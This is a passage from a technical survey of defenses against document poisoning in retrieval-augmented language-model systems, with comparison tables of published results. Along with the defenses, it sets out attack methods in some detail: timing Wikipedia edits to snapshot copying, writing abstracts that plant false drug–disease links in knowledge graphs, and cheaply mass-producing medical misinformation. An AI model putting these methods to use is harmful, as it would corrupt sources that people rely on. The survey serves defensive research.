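The figures from Mohanty and colleagues show that high agreement can't distinguish an entirely honest set of documents from an entirely planted one. With five planted documents, the panel's overlap is about 0.99, so its agreement can multiply the odds that a claim is true by at most 1.01. With one planted document, the overlap is about 0.13 and the limit is nearly 8. The attacker largely controls this limit by choosing how many documents to plant. Correlations between models' unaided answers, which go into the formula for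 effective votes, don't reveal this risk. Mohanty and colleagues overstate the result when they call agreement anti-correlated with correctness, because across the six rows agreement is slightly lower on average where attack success is higher (a correlation of −0.23).

The panel needs three model calls per question, or six if the first vote fails, while an undefended system needs one. Even with no attack, it discarded a legitimate document on 11 of 100 questions because the models sometimes worded the same fact differently and the system counted this as disagreement.

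Letting the panel members discuss the question may not help. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) points out that a majority vote always selects the planted answer whenever more than half the members give it, and that in a debate the majority's written reasoning can also sway the members who were right.

### One passage at a time

Mohanty and colleagues conclude that "Isolation, not vendor diversity, is what buys independence", and credit an earlier defense, RobustRAG, with the better design. In RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, a single model answers the question once from each retrieved passage alone, and the system then combines the answers. A malicious passage can corrupt the answer drawn from it but can't affect the answers drawn from the others.

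This makes it possible to prove a bound on the attacker's influence. Suppose a multiple-choice question has ten retrieved passages, one of them malicious. Of the nine honest passages, six lead to answer A, two lead to answer B, and one has nothing relevant. The attacker's passage can add one vote to B, which still loses six to three. In general, if k′ passages are malicious and the leading answer is ahead by more than k′ votes among the honest passages, nothing the attacker writes can change the result.

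Open questions are harder because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer and keeps the frequent ones. The model then writes a final answer from those keywords alone. Since k′ malicious passages can add at most k′ to any keyword's count, the researchers can list every set of keywords an attacker could produce and check the model's answer for each.

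In a second version, the model reads each passage separately, and the system adds up the probabilities it gives each possible next token. Each probability lies between 0 and 1, so k′ passages can't add more than k′ to any total. For long answers, if the top two totals are too close, the system uses the token the model would choose with no documents. Xiang and colleagues treat this fallback as safe because an attacker can't reach it through retrieval. If the model's training data was also poisoned, the fallback could reintroduce the planted claim.

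When one of the ten passages was malicious, RobustRAG provably answered 69–71% of multiple-choice questions about recent news correctly, whatever that passage contained. On open-ended questions from Natural Questions, the guarantee covered only 26–36%, although accuracy without an attack was 53–62%. Actual attacks did much less damage than the guarantee allows for, succeeding at most 15% of the time. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long to answer as an ordinary system. The increase is less than tenfold because each call reads only one passage.

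The guarantee requires useful honest passages to outnumber malicious ones. When five of the ten passages were malicious, it covered no questions. The limit can be much lower for an obscure subject. If only two of the ten passages contain the answer, an attacker needs just two to match them. Reading passages separately also doesn't make them independent, because one person may have written several.

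Later designs are meant to lose less information when they combine answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has a model answer from each document alone. A second, smaller model identifies which pairs of answers contradict each other. The system finds the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, breaks ties in favor of higher-ranked documents, and gives the whole group to the model for a final answer. The table shows accuracy in percent for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, with ten documents and at most one malicious.

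| System | No attack | Malicious document ranked first | Malicious document ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 |

These figures are for prompt injection, but Shen and colleagues report similar trends for false documents. They also prove that if the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents, the chance of a malicious one surviving shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. However, the proof requires a more accurate contradiction detector as that number grows. With m honest documents, the chance that the detector wrongly reports a contradiction between two of them must be below 1/(2m), which is about 6% for eight documents and 0.6% for 80.

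The two groups disagree about whether a document's rank is evidence that it can be trusted. Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have spent decades making it hard for manipulators to reach the top results. Xiang and colleagues assume an attacker can manipulate the ranking. Both can be right about different systems. Search over a company's own documents usually ranks texts only by similarity to the question, which the PoisonedRAG attack exploits.

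Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, avoid the extra model calls by working with the documents' vectors. Their system forms every possible group of n documents from the K that it retrieved and looks for the tightest cluster containing more than half of the groups. It then averages the documents in the group at the center. For this to work, groups with no planted document must be a majority. If ε documents are planted, the condition is

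C(K − ε, n) > ½ C(K, n),

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n documents from K. With ten documents in pairs, there are 45 groups. Two planted documents leave 28 clean pairs, which is enough, but three leave only 21. On MS MARCO with a fifth of the retrieved texts poisoned, the attack succeeded 1% of the time and accuracy was 71%. The accompanying theorem limits how far an attacker can move the averaged vector, which is not the same as guaranteeing a correct answer.

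### Asking without revealing the answer

All three designs stop working when the attacker has written most of the relevant documents. The checking model then has to answer from something else, and a sound procedure has three steps:

1. Write a question that doesn't reveal or presuppose the retrieved answer, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" instead of "Has Tim Cook replaced Sam Altman?"
2. Put it to the checking model without the documents and with web search switched off, and allow it to say that it doesn't know.
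3. Compare its answer with the retrieved claim afterwards, showing whoever makes the comparison only the two short answers.

Experiments on models as judges support hiding the proposed answer until the model has committed to its own. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a small Qwen model judged proposed solutions to problems. When it saw the proposed answer and had to verify it, it accepted 71.9% of the wrong ones. When it had to write its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%, even though the proposed answer was still visible. This suggests that committing first matters more than hiding the answer. But the model could solve 93% of these problems on its own, so it usually had a correct answer to commit to, and it saw a proposed answer rather than documents with invented evidence. Hiding the answer takes no extra work and removes the risk that seeing it will sway the model.

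Telling a model to be careful is a weaker remedy than withholding the documents. In a classification task described in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), GPT-4.1 chose a particular wrong label 11.4% of the time on its own and 18.7% when background information presented that label as an earlier verdict. A warning nearly eliminated the increase. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not, and 13% of previously correct answers still changed to the wrong label.

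The wording of the question matters too. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a model draft an answer, write questions to check it and then answer those questions. In their example, a draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but when asked separately where she was born, the model answers Chicago. On a set of difficult list questions, 15% of the items in the final lists were correct if the model could see its draft while checking, and 22% if it couldn't. The 22% fell to 19% when the checking questions were yes-or-no, and Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact such a question contained.

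Independent training has some value even when the checking model sees the answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models accepted more wrong solutions from models whose solutions resembled their own. Removing the documents does not make models independent either. Manrique and colleagues gave their models no documents and still found that they chose the same wrong options.

No published study appears to have tested the same panel on planted claims with and without the documents. The closest evidence is the experiment in which misleading documents overturned more than half of two models' correct answers, but it tested each model separately.

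### What a model can't answer from memory

The main objection to this procedure is that a model's memory contains less information than a library of documents. Xiang and colleagues measured this for Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. It answered 30% of Natural Questions correctly from memory and 41% when given ten passages, one of them poisoned. On recent news the figures were 8% and 16%. Replacing the documents with this model's memory would therefore have been less accurate than using them with no defense. Current models have far more knowledge, but they will always lack news from after their training.

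When a model is used only as a check, an answer of "I don't know" does little harm, as long as the system doesn't treat it as confirmation. A wrong answer does more harm because it falsely contradicts a correct document. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) measures the trade-off between the two in small models on trivia questions. The rows below are for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures, assuming that a false claim never matches the model's answer.

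| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer | Likelihood ratio of contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer once | 80% | 15% | 5% | 1/6.4 |
| Training to check its own answer | 75% | 10% | 15% | 1/8.4 |
| Answer only if repeated attempts agree | 58% | 2% | 40% | 1/29 |

In the second row, the model learned to ask itself a related question and to decline to answer if the results were inconsistent. The third method requires no training, but it needs several calls per question and loses more than a quarter of the correct answers. However, a contradiction then provides more than four times as much evidence against a claim. This suits a defender who mainly wants to catch false documents and can leave many claims unchecked.

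Neither method would reliably detect a planted belief, because a model that has learned one may repeat it on every attempt. The methods also don't help with facts the model never learned. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that their method beat the search-based system PerplexityAI on common facts about people but lost to it on very rare ones, for which a model needs documents.

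## Curated reference corpora

A curated reference corpus can contain rare facts that a model never learned. Nothing enters the corpus without approval from an editor, a committee or a program with fixed rules. How well the corpus works as a check depends on what the approval process tests and how an attacker could bypass it.

| Kind of corpus | Who controls the gate | How a false claim gets in |
|---|---|---|
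| Edited reference work, such as a drug handbook or an official register | Editors, reviewers or officials | The attacker persuades an editor, files a false record or misleads the sources that editors consult |
| Knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between named things | A committee, or software that extracts links from documents | The attacker gets a link past the committee, or publishes a document from which the software extracts it |
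| Dated snapshot of an open resource, such as a copy of Wikipedia | Volunteers who review edits, until the moment of copying | The attacker has a false edit in place at that moment |

Many of the checks that decide what enters a corpus don't test whether it is true. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, sorted the parts of the Pile by how easily a user could have slipped medical misinformation into them. They rated a large preprint server as stable because moderators screen its papers, but they describe the screening as covering offensive language, unscientific content and plagiarism, so a false paper in good scientific prose would pass. They also rated Project Gutenberg as stable because nobody can now corrupt a book published a century ago, but the medical advice in such a book is also a century old.

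### Checking medical text against a graph

Alber and colleagues poisoned several small models with false medical articles. Generating 50,000 of these articles cost less than $100. A model with 4 billion parameters produced significantly more harmful text when just 0.001% of its training data was misinformation. Telling this model to follow the best medical evidence didn't significantly help, and neither did giving it a relevant abstract from PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers. But the model had no instruction tuning, so it may have been bad at using the abstract.

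They had more success with screening a model's output against a knowledge graph. The check has four steps:

1. GPT-4 extracts each medical claim as a triplet of two things and the relation between them, such as "aspirin", "does not treat" and "hemorrhagic stroke".
2. A small medical language model finds the closest concepts and relation in the graph. This lets "lung cancer" match "lung carcinoma".
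3. The program looks up the matched triplet. If the graph contains it, the claim passes. If not, the program treats the claim as false.
4. If the claim contained a negation, the program reverses the verdict. The graph has no link from aspirin to treating hemorrhagic stroke, so the claim that aspirin does not treat it passes.

Alber and colleagues mainly used BIOS, a graph that software compiled from PubMed's abstracts and full papers. After they removed synonyms, it had 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets. They also tried the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), in which the US National Institutes of Health links terms from more than 200 medical vocabularies.

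The check with BIOS caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. The second figure is high partly because about 71% of the test passages were harmful. The reported recall, precision and accuracy imply that the check also flagged roughly 55% of the harmless passages.

| Graph | Harmful passages flagged | Harmless passages flagged | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
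|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS | 92% | 56% | 5.4 | 1/1.6 |
| UMLS | 95% | 92% | 1.5 | 1/1.03 |

In a library where one passage in a hundred is harmful, the BIOS check would raise about 61 false alarms for every harmful passage it caught. A flag is very weak evidence of harm because the program counts a missing link as a contradiction, though a pass is useful evidence that a passage is sound. UMLS did worst because it contained only about 11% of the true relations in the test, and it lacked even a path from appendicitis to appendectomy.

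Alber and colleagues tested the lookup on true triplets from BIOS and false ones made by shuffling them, and it was right 99.4% of the time. Most of the errors on real text must therefore come from gaps in the graph and from mistakes in extracting and matching claims.

Some claims don't fit into triplets. A link can record that a drug may cause bleeding, but not how often or at what dose. This matters because one of the prompts for the fake articles suggested playing down side effects. GPT-4 is also instructed to leave out vague relationships when it extracts triplets, so insinuations are never checked against the graph. The check also flags true claims about drugs newer than the graph.

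FAITH, a later system described in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), handles gaps better. If it can't find an entity that a claim mentions, it labels the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score. For other claims, it finds the shortest path between the entities in the graph and scores the path by its length and relations, so it doesn't need a direct link. This made UMLS usable. FAITH's scores for answers to 16 medical questions correlated at 0.70 with the ratings of 20 British clinicians. It was less good at finding the claim that a clinician considered most wrong, with 65% precision and 59% recall.

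FAITH's tests used ordinary model errors, so they don't show how it would handle an attacker. Even random false links, equal in number to 20% of the real ones, made its scores worse when added to the graph. An attacker would choose which link to add, and a link planted directly between a drug and a disease would be the shortest path between them.

### One abstract among 3.8 million

An attacker can corrupt a graph that software builds from papers without having to persuade a committee. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested how much one false abstract could affect a graph built from 3,818,528 real ones. They mixed the false abstracts into their own copy of the collection and published none of them.

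The researchers first tried a crude method, replacing the drug and disease in a real abstract with a pair that had no link in the graph. They then ran four extraction programs on the altered text. At least 30% of 2,000 such pairs became linked. When they also replaced 60% of the words at random, which would hide the copying from plagiarism software, at least 20% still became linked.

The full system, Scorpius, writes more natural text. It first picks a missing link, not necessarily the direct one from drug to disease, that would promote the drug without looking suspicious. ChatGPT then writes an abstract that implies the link, and a biomedical model rewrites the abstract so that software will still extract the link from it. With one abstract, Scorpius moved 71.3% of drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten in a ranking of drugs by relevance to the disease.

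That headline figure matters for using the graph to look for new treatments, but the 30% from the crude method is more relevant to checking facts, because a check like the one with BIOS tests only whether a link exists. Suppose an attacker gets a false abstract into the collection before the graph's next update, and the software extracts the link 30% of the time. The overlap b is then 0.3, and the likelihood ratio of a pass falls from 5.4 to 1.2.

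The risk is greatest for obscure subjects. When papers imply different relations between the same drug and disease, the software takes a majority vote, but when only one abstract covers a pair, the software accepts the relation it implies. Yang and colleagues found that rare and new drugs were easier to promote, and that larger and more varied graphs were harder to poison. In most tests, a graph built from peer-reviewed papers was also harder to poison than one of the same size built from preprints.

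A strict filter on suspicious links weakened the attack but also removed many real links. When GPT-4 screened the abstracts instead, 78.2% of the malicious ones got through even at a strict setting.

Later work has not removed the weakness. The invented histories that Chen and colleagues used against GraphRAG exploit it in graphs on any subject, although very short texts failed because they couldn't connect the false fact to the true ones. Medical writers still recommend knowledge bases as one safeguard among several, as in *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*. That seems sensible if the defender knows how and when the graph was made. A graph finished in 2022 can't contain a link from an abstract published in 2026, however poor the software that built it.

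### Edits timed to a snapshot

A dated snapshot has the same advantage against claims that first appeared after it was copied. The defender also knows the date of every sentence in it, which nobody knows for the training data of most old models. Its weak point is the moment of copying, when it can pick up false claims that are already circulating.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could get false claims into copies of Wikipedia by editing articles just before they are copied. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time will rarely be in place when someone copies the page. But Wikipedia asks people not to crawl the live site and publishes complete copies instead. Copying of the English edition starts on the 1st and 20th of each month, so an attacker can plan when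 to make the edit. The copy then keeps the false edit even if a volunteer reverts it on the live site five minutes later.

The copying takes nearly a day, and the attacker needs to know when it will reach a particular article. Several programs work through the articles in order of their identification numbers, at almost the same speed each time, and Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, publishes the starting time. The attacker can therefore estimate

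copying time ≈ start of this snapshot + (copying time in the last snapshot − start of the last snapshot).

The last snapshot doesn't record when each article was copied, but the public edit history narrows down the time by showing which edits the snapshot included and which it missed. Carlini and colleagues concluded that an attacker could place an edit within an hour of the copying, on average. About 32% of reversions take longer than an hour. They estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits to English Wikipedia would end up in the snapshot if the attacker chose the best timing.

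The researchers made no edits themselves, and limits on how fast one account can edit would keep an attacker from altering 6.5% of the whole encyclopedia. An attacker targeting one article has an easier task and can try again after each reversion. Many smaller editions are also more exposed, because copying them takes less time and is easier to predict. Of the 35 other languages they examined, 22 were easier to poison than English, with the most vulnerable at 25.3%.

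In the earlier illustration, an overlap of 0.065 reduces the likelihood ratio of agreement from 16 to 7.2, and an overlap of 0.253 reduces it to 2.8. These figures cover only edits that a volunteer would soon revert. A plausible false sentence in an article that few people read may stay for years, so its author doesn't need to time the edit.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two ways for Wikipedia to keep malicious edits out of its snapshots. The first is to copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. Since reviewers take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, this would protect about 89.5% of articles from an edit made at an arbitrary time, unless the attacker kept restoring it. The second is to delay releasing each snapshot and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. With a five-minute delay, the snapshot would include 50% of reversions; with a one-day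 delay, it would include 90%.

Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the problem, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots. Dataset maintainers did adopt a remedy for a different attack described in the same paper. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and some of the addresses belong to expired domains that anyone can buy. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in every dataset examined. Six datasets now publish a hash for each image, a short code that changes if the file does, so users can discard any image altered since the list was made. Three other datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

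The same attack would work on a reference corpus that consists of links to trusted sites. The defender should store copies of the content instead of relying on hashes to detect changes, because a hash check also rejects content with harmless changes. In one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million images were still online five years later, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly.

Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit, so a defender can build a reference from sentences that have survived for, say, a month, without waiting for Wikimedia to change its procedure. This removes nearly all quickly reverted vandalism but leaves the reference a month out of date.

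### Adding correct texts to the library

A defender could add the reference corpus to the retrieval library instead of keeping it separate, so that true texts outnumber the planted one. Zhang and colleagues tested an idealized version of this defense against their single-document attack. For each targeted question, GPT-4o-mini wrote five texts that supported the correct answer, and the system retrieved ten documents instead of the usual five. The figures are attack success rates in percent, before and after the defense. "Plain" is the single-document attack, and "rewritten" is the same attack after a language model has made its prose more natural.

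| Attack, with one planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PoisonedRAG design | 69 → 14 | 83 → 1 | 69 → 17 |
| Zhang and colleagues, plain | 97 → 80 | 98 → 74 | 92 → 72 |
| Zhang and colleagues, rewritten | 95 → 81 | 97 → 74 | 96 → 77 |

The correct texts nearly defeated the older attack on HotpotQA and greatly weakened it elsewhere. The newer attack still succeeded at least 72% of the time. Its planted text presents the correct answer as an error repeated in many outdated sources, so five more documents giving that answer seem to confirm that claim.

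This test favored the defense. To write the five texts, the defender had to know which questions the attacker would target and the correct answer to each. A defender with that knowledge could skip retrieval and return the answer. A real defender would have to add general reference material and hope it covered the question, which would presumably work less well.

The result is a good reason to keep the reference corpus out of the library and consult it separately, as with a checking model. The reference is then not read alongside planted text that could explain it away.

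### Where editors get their information

Editors who keep an attacker out of their own files can still copy a falsehood from elsewhere. The invented disease bixonimania got into a journal this way, in a paper the journal later retracted. People who write reference works read the same web as everyone else, and language models produce a growing share of it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026, and that the share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

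Language models are also widely used in writing journal papers. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, 89% of new papers in PubMed Central, a public archive of biomedical research, were written with some help from a model. The estimate comes from comparing how often papers use 379 words that models favor with how often they did before such models were common. Most of this help may be harmless, since correcting the grammar of a true sentence doesn't make it false. But the method detects only style, so it can't show how many authors also took facts from a model.

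Evidence from Wikipedia comes closer to measuring errors. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) is a report by Wiki Education, a nonprofit whose programs bring in about 19% of new active editors on the English edition. Wiki Education ran a detector on 3,078 articles from its participants, which flagged 178 (about 6%) as AI-written. Few of these cited invented sources, but more than two thirds failed verification, which Wiki Education defines as citing a real and relevant source that doesn't contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification.

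A Wikipedia sentence that its cited source doesn't support may still be true, but it is a problem for a defender who uses Wikipedia as a check. It appears to come from the source, when it may have come from a model's parametric knowledge. If that model had learned a planted claim, Wikipedia would now repeat the claim with a citation, and agreement between the model and Wikipedia would not be independent confirmation.

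Wiki Education's follow-up, *Generative AI and Wikipedia*, reports that the share of flagged articles has fallen each term since the organization began intervening in mid-2025. These editors are newcomers in a supervised program, so the original rate and the decline may not apply to Wikipedia as a whole. The evidence for the whole encyclopedia is only indirect. For example, *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) finds that changes in Wikipedia's style largely match models' stylistic tendencies.

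Dependence can be much greater in other languages. According to *Machines in the Margins* (2025), programs generated more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions. Wikipedia has used such programs almost from the start, originally to turn US census results into articles. Such an article is as reliable as the table behind it, and one altered table could put errors into thousands of articles.

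Translation carries claims from one language edition of Wikipedia to another, so a defender who compares the German and English articles on a subject may be comparing an article with its own translation. 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* describes OKA, an organization whose translators use language models. OKA recommended Grok, then switched to ChatGPT and Claude after finding them more accurate in its own tests. Wikipedia's editors decided not to ban the practice, but they will block any OKA translator who receives four valid warnings within six months for content that fails verification.

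A reference written before language models were widely used avoids this kind of dependence. For newer material, the defender has to follow the citation to the original record and check that it contains the claim. A digital signature can show who issued the record, but not whether its author copied the claim from elsewhere.

### Coverage, delay and editing cost

The best reference depends on the subject. The table gives rough judgments, not measurements.

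| Subject | Possible reference | What it leaves out | Typical delay | Who bears the editing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Clinical guidelines, medical vocabularies | Rare diseases, new drugs, questions of degree | Months to years | Expert reviewers |
| Law | Official texts of statutes and judgments | How courts will apply them | Days to weeks | Governments, plus lawyers who track which rulings still stand |
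| Software | Vendors' documentation, vulnerability databases | Behavior in a particular installation | Days to months | Vendors and security researchers |
| Companies | Official registers and filings | Most of what a company does between filings | Weeks to months | The companies, which can also file false records |
| Current events | Wikipedia | Local and minor events | Minutes to days | Volunteers |
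| A firm's internal rules | The firm's own approved documents | Anything nobody wrote down | Set by the firm | The firm |

A missing entry is strong evidence against a claim only if the reference is nearly complete, as a company register is. UMLS lacked about 89% of the true relations that Alber and colleagues tested. Even if it lacked every false one, a missing link would be about 89% as likely for a true claim as for a false one, which is almost no evidence against the claim. A defender should find out how much a reference omits before counting a missing entry as evidence against a document.

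An out-of-date reference causes the same false alarms as an old model, but editors can revise the reference. Suppose frequent revision reduces the share of true claims that report changes not yet in the reference from 10% to 1%. In the earlier illustration, the likelihood ratio of a contradiction then falls from 1/6.4 to 1/14, so a contradiction becomes more than twice as strong as evidence against the claim.

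Revision takes a lot of work, however, while false articles are cheap to produce. Alber and colleagues paid about a fifth of a cent for each one. Wiki Education had about half of its staff spend a month reviewing its 178 flagged articles, and it believes the cleanup took far longer than the editors had spent writing the articles. A defender who can't review a whole library this way could reserve such reviews for the claims that would do the most harm if false, such as drug doses.

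## Weighting sources by provenance

Editors can review only a small part of what a retrieval system might fetch. For the rest, a defender can weight sources by provenance, keeping ordinary documents in the library but giving some more influence than others. The defender can use the record of a document's origin to answer three separate questions.

| Question | Typical evidence | What it leaves open |
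|---|---|---|
| Who published this? | A web address, a digital signature | Whether the publisher is honest and well informed |
| Has anyone altered it since? | A hash or signature that still matches | Whether the original was right |
| What did the publisher copy it from? | Citations, shared wording, shared mistakes | Whether the earlier source was right |

Provenance can help a defender work out how many separate sources are behind a claim, and whether a particular attacker could have added to or changed them. It doesn't show whether the claim is true. A company can sign a press release that overstates its revenue, and the release can reach every reader unaltered.

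### Counting copies as one source

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false before retrieval, and that six retrieved pages support it while two oppose it. Each page has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of its own side. If all eight are independent, the odds that the claim is true are 3⁶/3² = 81 to 1. The defender then discovers that five of the six supporting pages copy one press release. Those five count as one source, which leaves two independent supporters against two opponents and reduces the odds to 3²/3², or even. If an attacker wrote the release, one planted text accounted for five of the six supporting pages.

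*Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, gives a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a "second bankruptcy" of United Airlines as examples of false reports that spread this way.

Copied claims are rarely labeled as copies, so a defender usually has to infer copying from what the sources contain. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) bases a method on the observation that shared errors are much stronger evidence of copying than shared truths. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two independent sources seldom give the same wrong answer.

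Let ε be the probability that a source is wrong, n the number of possible wrong answers, and c the probability that a copier takes a given answer from the other source. Two independent sources are both right with probability (1 − ε)² and give the same wrong answer with probability ε²/n. Comparing these with the probabilities for a copier shows how much each observation multiplies the odds of copying. The last column uses ε = 0.2, n = 100 and c = 0.8, the values in the paper's main test.

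| Observation about two sources | Factor | Value |
|---|---|---|
| They give the same true answer | c/(1 − ε) + 1 − c | 1.2 |
| They give the same false answer | cn/ε + 1 − c | 400 |
| They give different answers | 1 − c | 0.2 |

If the initial probability of copying is 20%, three shared true answers raise it only to 30%, while one shared false answer raises it to 99%. A shared false answer is weaker evidence of copying when it is a popular misconception. If there are only two plausible wrong answers, sharing one multiplies the odds of copying by about 8 instead of 400.

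The calculation requires knowing which answers are false, which in turn depends on who copied. Dong and colleagues therefore start from rough guesses and alternate between estimating the two. In their example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. One source is entirely right, but two others copy the faulty list of a third, so a majority vote gets three employers wrong. At first the method gives an 87% probability that the best source and another fairly accurate one are connected, because they share three answers. Once it treats those answers as true, the probability drops to 18%, while the three faulty lists still look connected. Discounting the copies corrects two of the three mistakes, and giving accurate sources more weight corrects the last.

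A copier may have checked or added some entries itself, so the method reduces its vote to 1 − c instead of discarding it. In the press release example, the first of the five pages would keep a full vote and the other four would get 0.2 each. With the sixth page, the supporters have 2.8 votes against 2, and the odds are 3^0.8, or about 2.4 to 1.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on the author lists that 877 online bookstores gave for 1,263 books. They checked 100 of the books against the covers.

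| Method | Correct author lists |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% |
| Weight stores by accuracy, ignore copying | 79% |
| Discount copies only | 83% |
| Weight by accuracy and discount copies | 87% |
| The same, with partial credit for similar lists | 89% |

The ten most-copied stores were large, averaging 460 books compared with 28 for all stores. But a vote among those ten was right only 58% of the time, so neither size nor popularity is a safe substitute for a measured record of accuracy. In a simulation with many copiers, weighting sources by accuracy without checking for copying did worse than a plain vote, because a heavily copied source seems to have wide support and therefore looks accurate.

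### Scoring the web

Xin Luna Dong later led a project at Google that scored websites by the accuracy of their facts. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, define a source's accuracy as the probability that it gives the right value for a fact, if it gives any value at all. Their calculation alternates in a similar way:

1. Assume that every source is right 80% of the time.
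2. For each fact, combine the sources' values to estimate how probable each value is.
3. Reset each source's accuracy to the average probability of the values it gives.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers settle.

The project used 16 programs to extract facts from pages, and the programs introduced far more errors than the pages contained. In the paper's illustration, four pages call Barack Obama American and two call him Kenyan, but five programs of uneven quality together extract each nationality twelve times. The model therefore estimates the programs' reliability separately from the sites', so that a site doesn't lose trust because a program misread it. A RAG system that uses a language model to extract claims also needs to separate extraction errors from source errors.

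Dong and colleagues used 2.8 billion extracted facts to score the accuracy of 119 million pages. The scores had almost no relation to PageRank, Google's link-based measure for ranking pages. Gossip sites, for example, often have a high PageRank. The error fell by about half when the starting accuracies came from Freebase, a large public database of facts, instead of the 80% default. However, Freebase also supplied many of the answers used for grading.

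The model treats sites as independent because detecting copies among billions of sources was still unsolved. A source with accuracy A multiplies the odds of its value over a rival value by nA/(1 − A). With n = 10, the factor is 190 for a site that is right 95% of the time and 40 for one that is right 80% of the time. Two 80% sites that agree have a combined factor of 1,600, so they outweigh the 95% site. That is reasonable if two sites rarely make the same mistake by accident, but an attacker who owns both can make them give the same false value.

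### Documents with signatures

A publisher can also declare a document's origin with a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, builds a defense on signatures for government systems that answer questions about taxes and benefits. It has five layers:

1. **Admission.** Each document comes with an attestation, which contains a hash of its text, its source, a trust score, the time and a signature. The system removes invisible text before computing the hash, and blocks unsigned and forged documents.
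2. **Retrieval.** The system multiplies each document's similarity to the question by its trust score. The score is 1.0 for the US Code, 0.8 for agency publications, 0.6 for reports by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), 0.3 for public comments and 0.1 for unknown sources.
3. **Assembly.** A group of passages gets the trust label of its least trusted member. The system also compares new documents with the existing library. It flags a document that resembles an official text without nearly matching it, has too few similar documents to support it, or lies far from the average vector for its topic.
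4. **Generation.** The model sees the trust label of each passage and cites its sources.
5. **Response.** The system answers, answers with a warning or refuses, and keeps a log.

An agency without signatures can start with weaker evidence, such as a document's web address, but this lowers the maximum trust score the document can receive.

Patil tested the design with 500 Wikipedia passages, 63 planted documents and 200 questions. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

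| Attacker | No defense | Signatures only | Content checks only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a signature | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outsider with a forged signature | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker who hides text in a document | 8.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insider with a valid key | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Insider who also knows the defense | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Signatures stopped every outsider but no insiders, so the overlap b for signed documents depends on whether the attacker has a key. It is close to zero for an attacker without a key, even one who has filled every model's training data with the claim, and close to one for an attacker with a key.

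The content checks stopped every attack without any help from signatures, but the test seems to have been too easy to separate good threshold settings from bad ones, since the results stayed exactly the same when Patil varied the thresholds over wide ranges. The reported false alarm rate of zero may also be a poor guide to normal use, because the checks apply only to new documents and Patil describes no test with honest new ones. A genuine change in tax law would also resemble the old official text without matching it, so the checks could flag it.

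The checks also rely on the existing library being clean. When Patil poisoned 5% of it beforehand, attack success rose to 5.7%, and at 10% it reached 12.9%. An insider who changed a single number in each of 20 existing documents, for example 1788 to 1789, succeeded 17.5% of the time. The edited passages had almost the same vectors as the originals. Storing a hash of every document and checking it regularly would reveal such an edit, unless the insider could also approve the new version. Mohanty and colleagues describe a different system, also called RAGShield, that extracts the numbers from a document and compares them with several sources and with a calendar of when official figures are due to change.

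Patil also offers a proof that if a share p of the library has valid signatures, outsiders can succeed at most 1 − p times as often as before. The proof wrongly assumes that attack success is proportional to the unsigned share of the library. Zou and colleagues needed only five texts among millions. If a library is 99% signed but still accepts unsigned documents, an attacker can submit an unsigned one on the target question, and only its low trust score will count against it.

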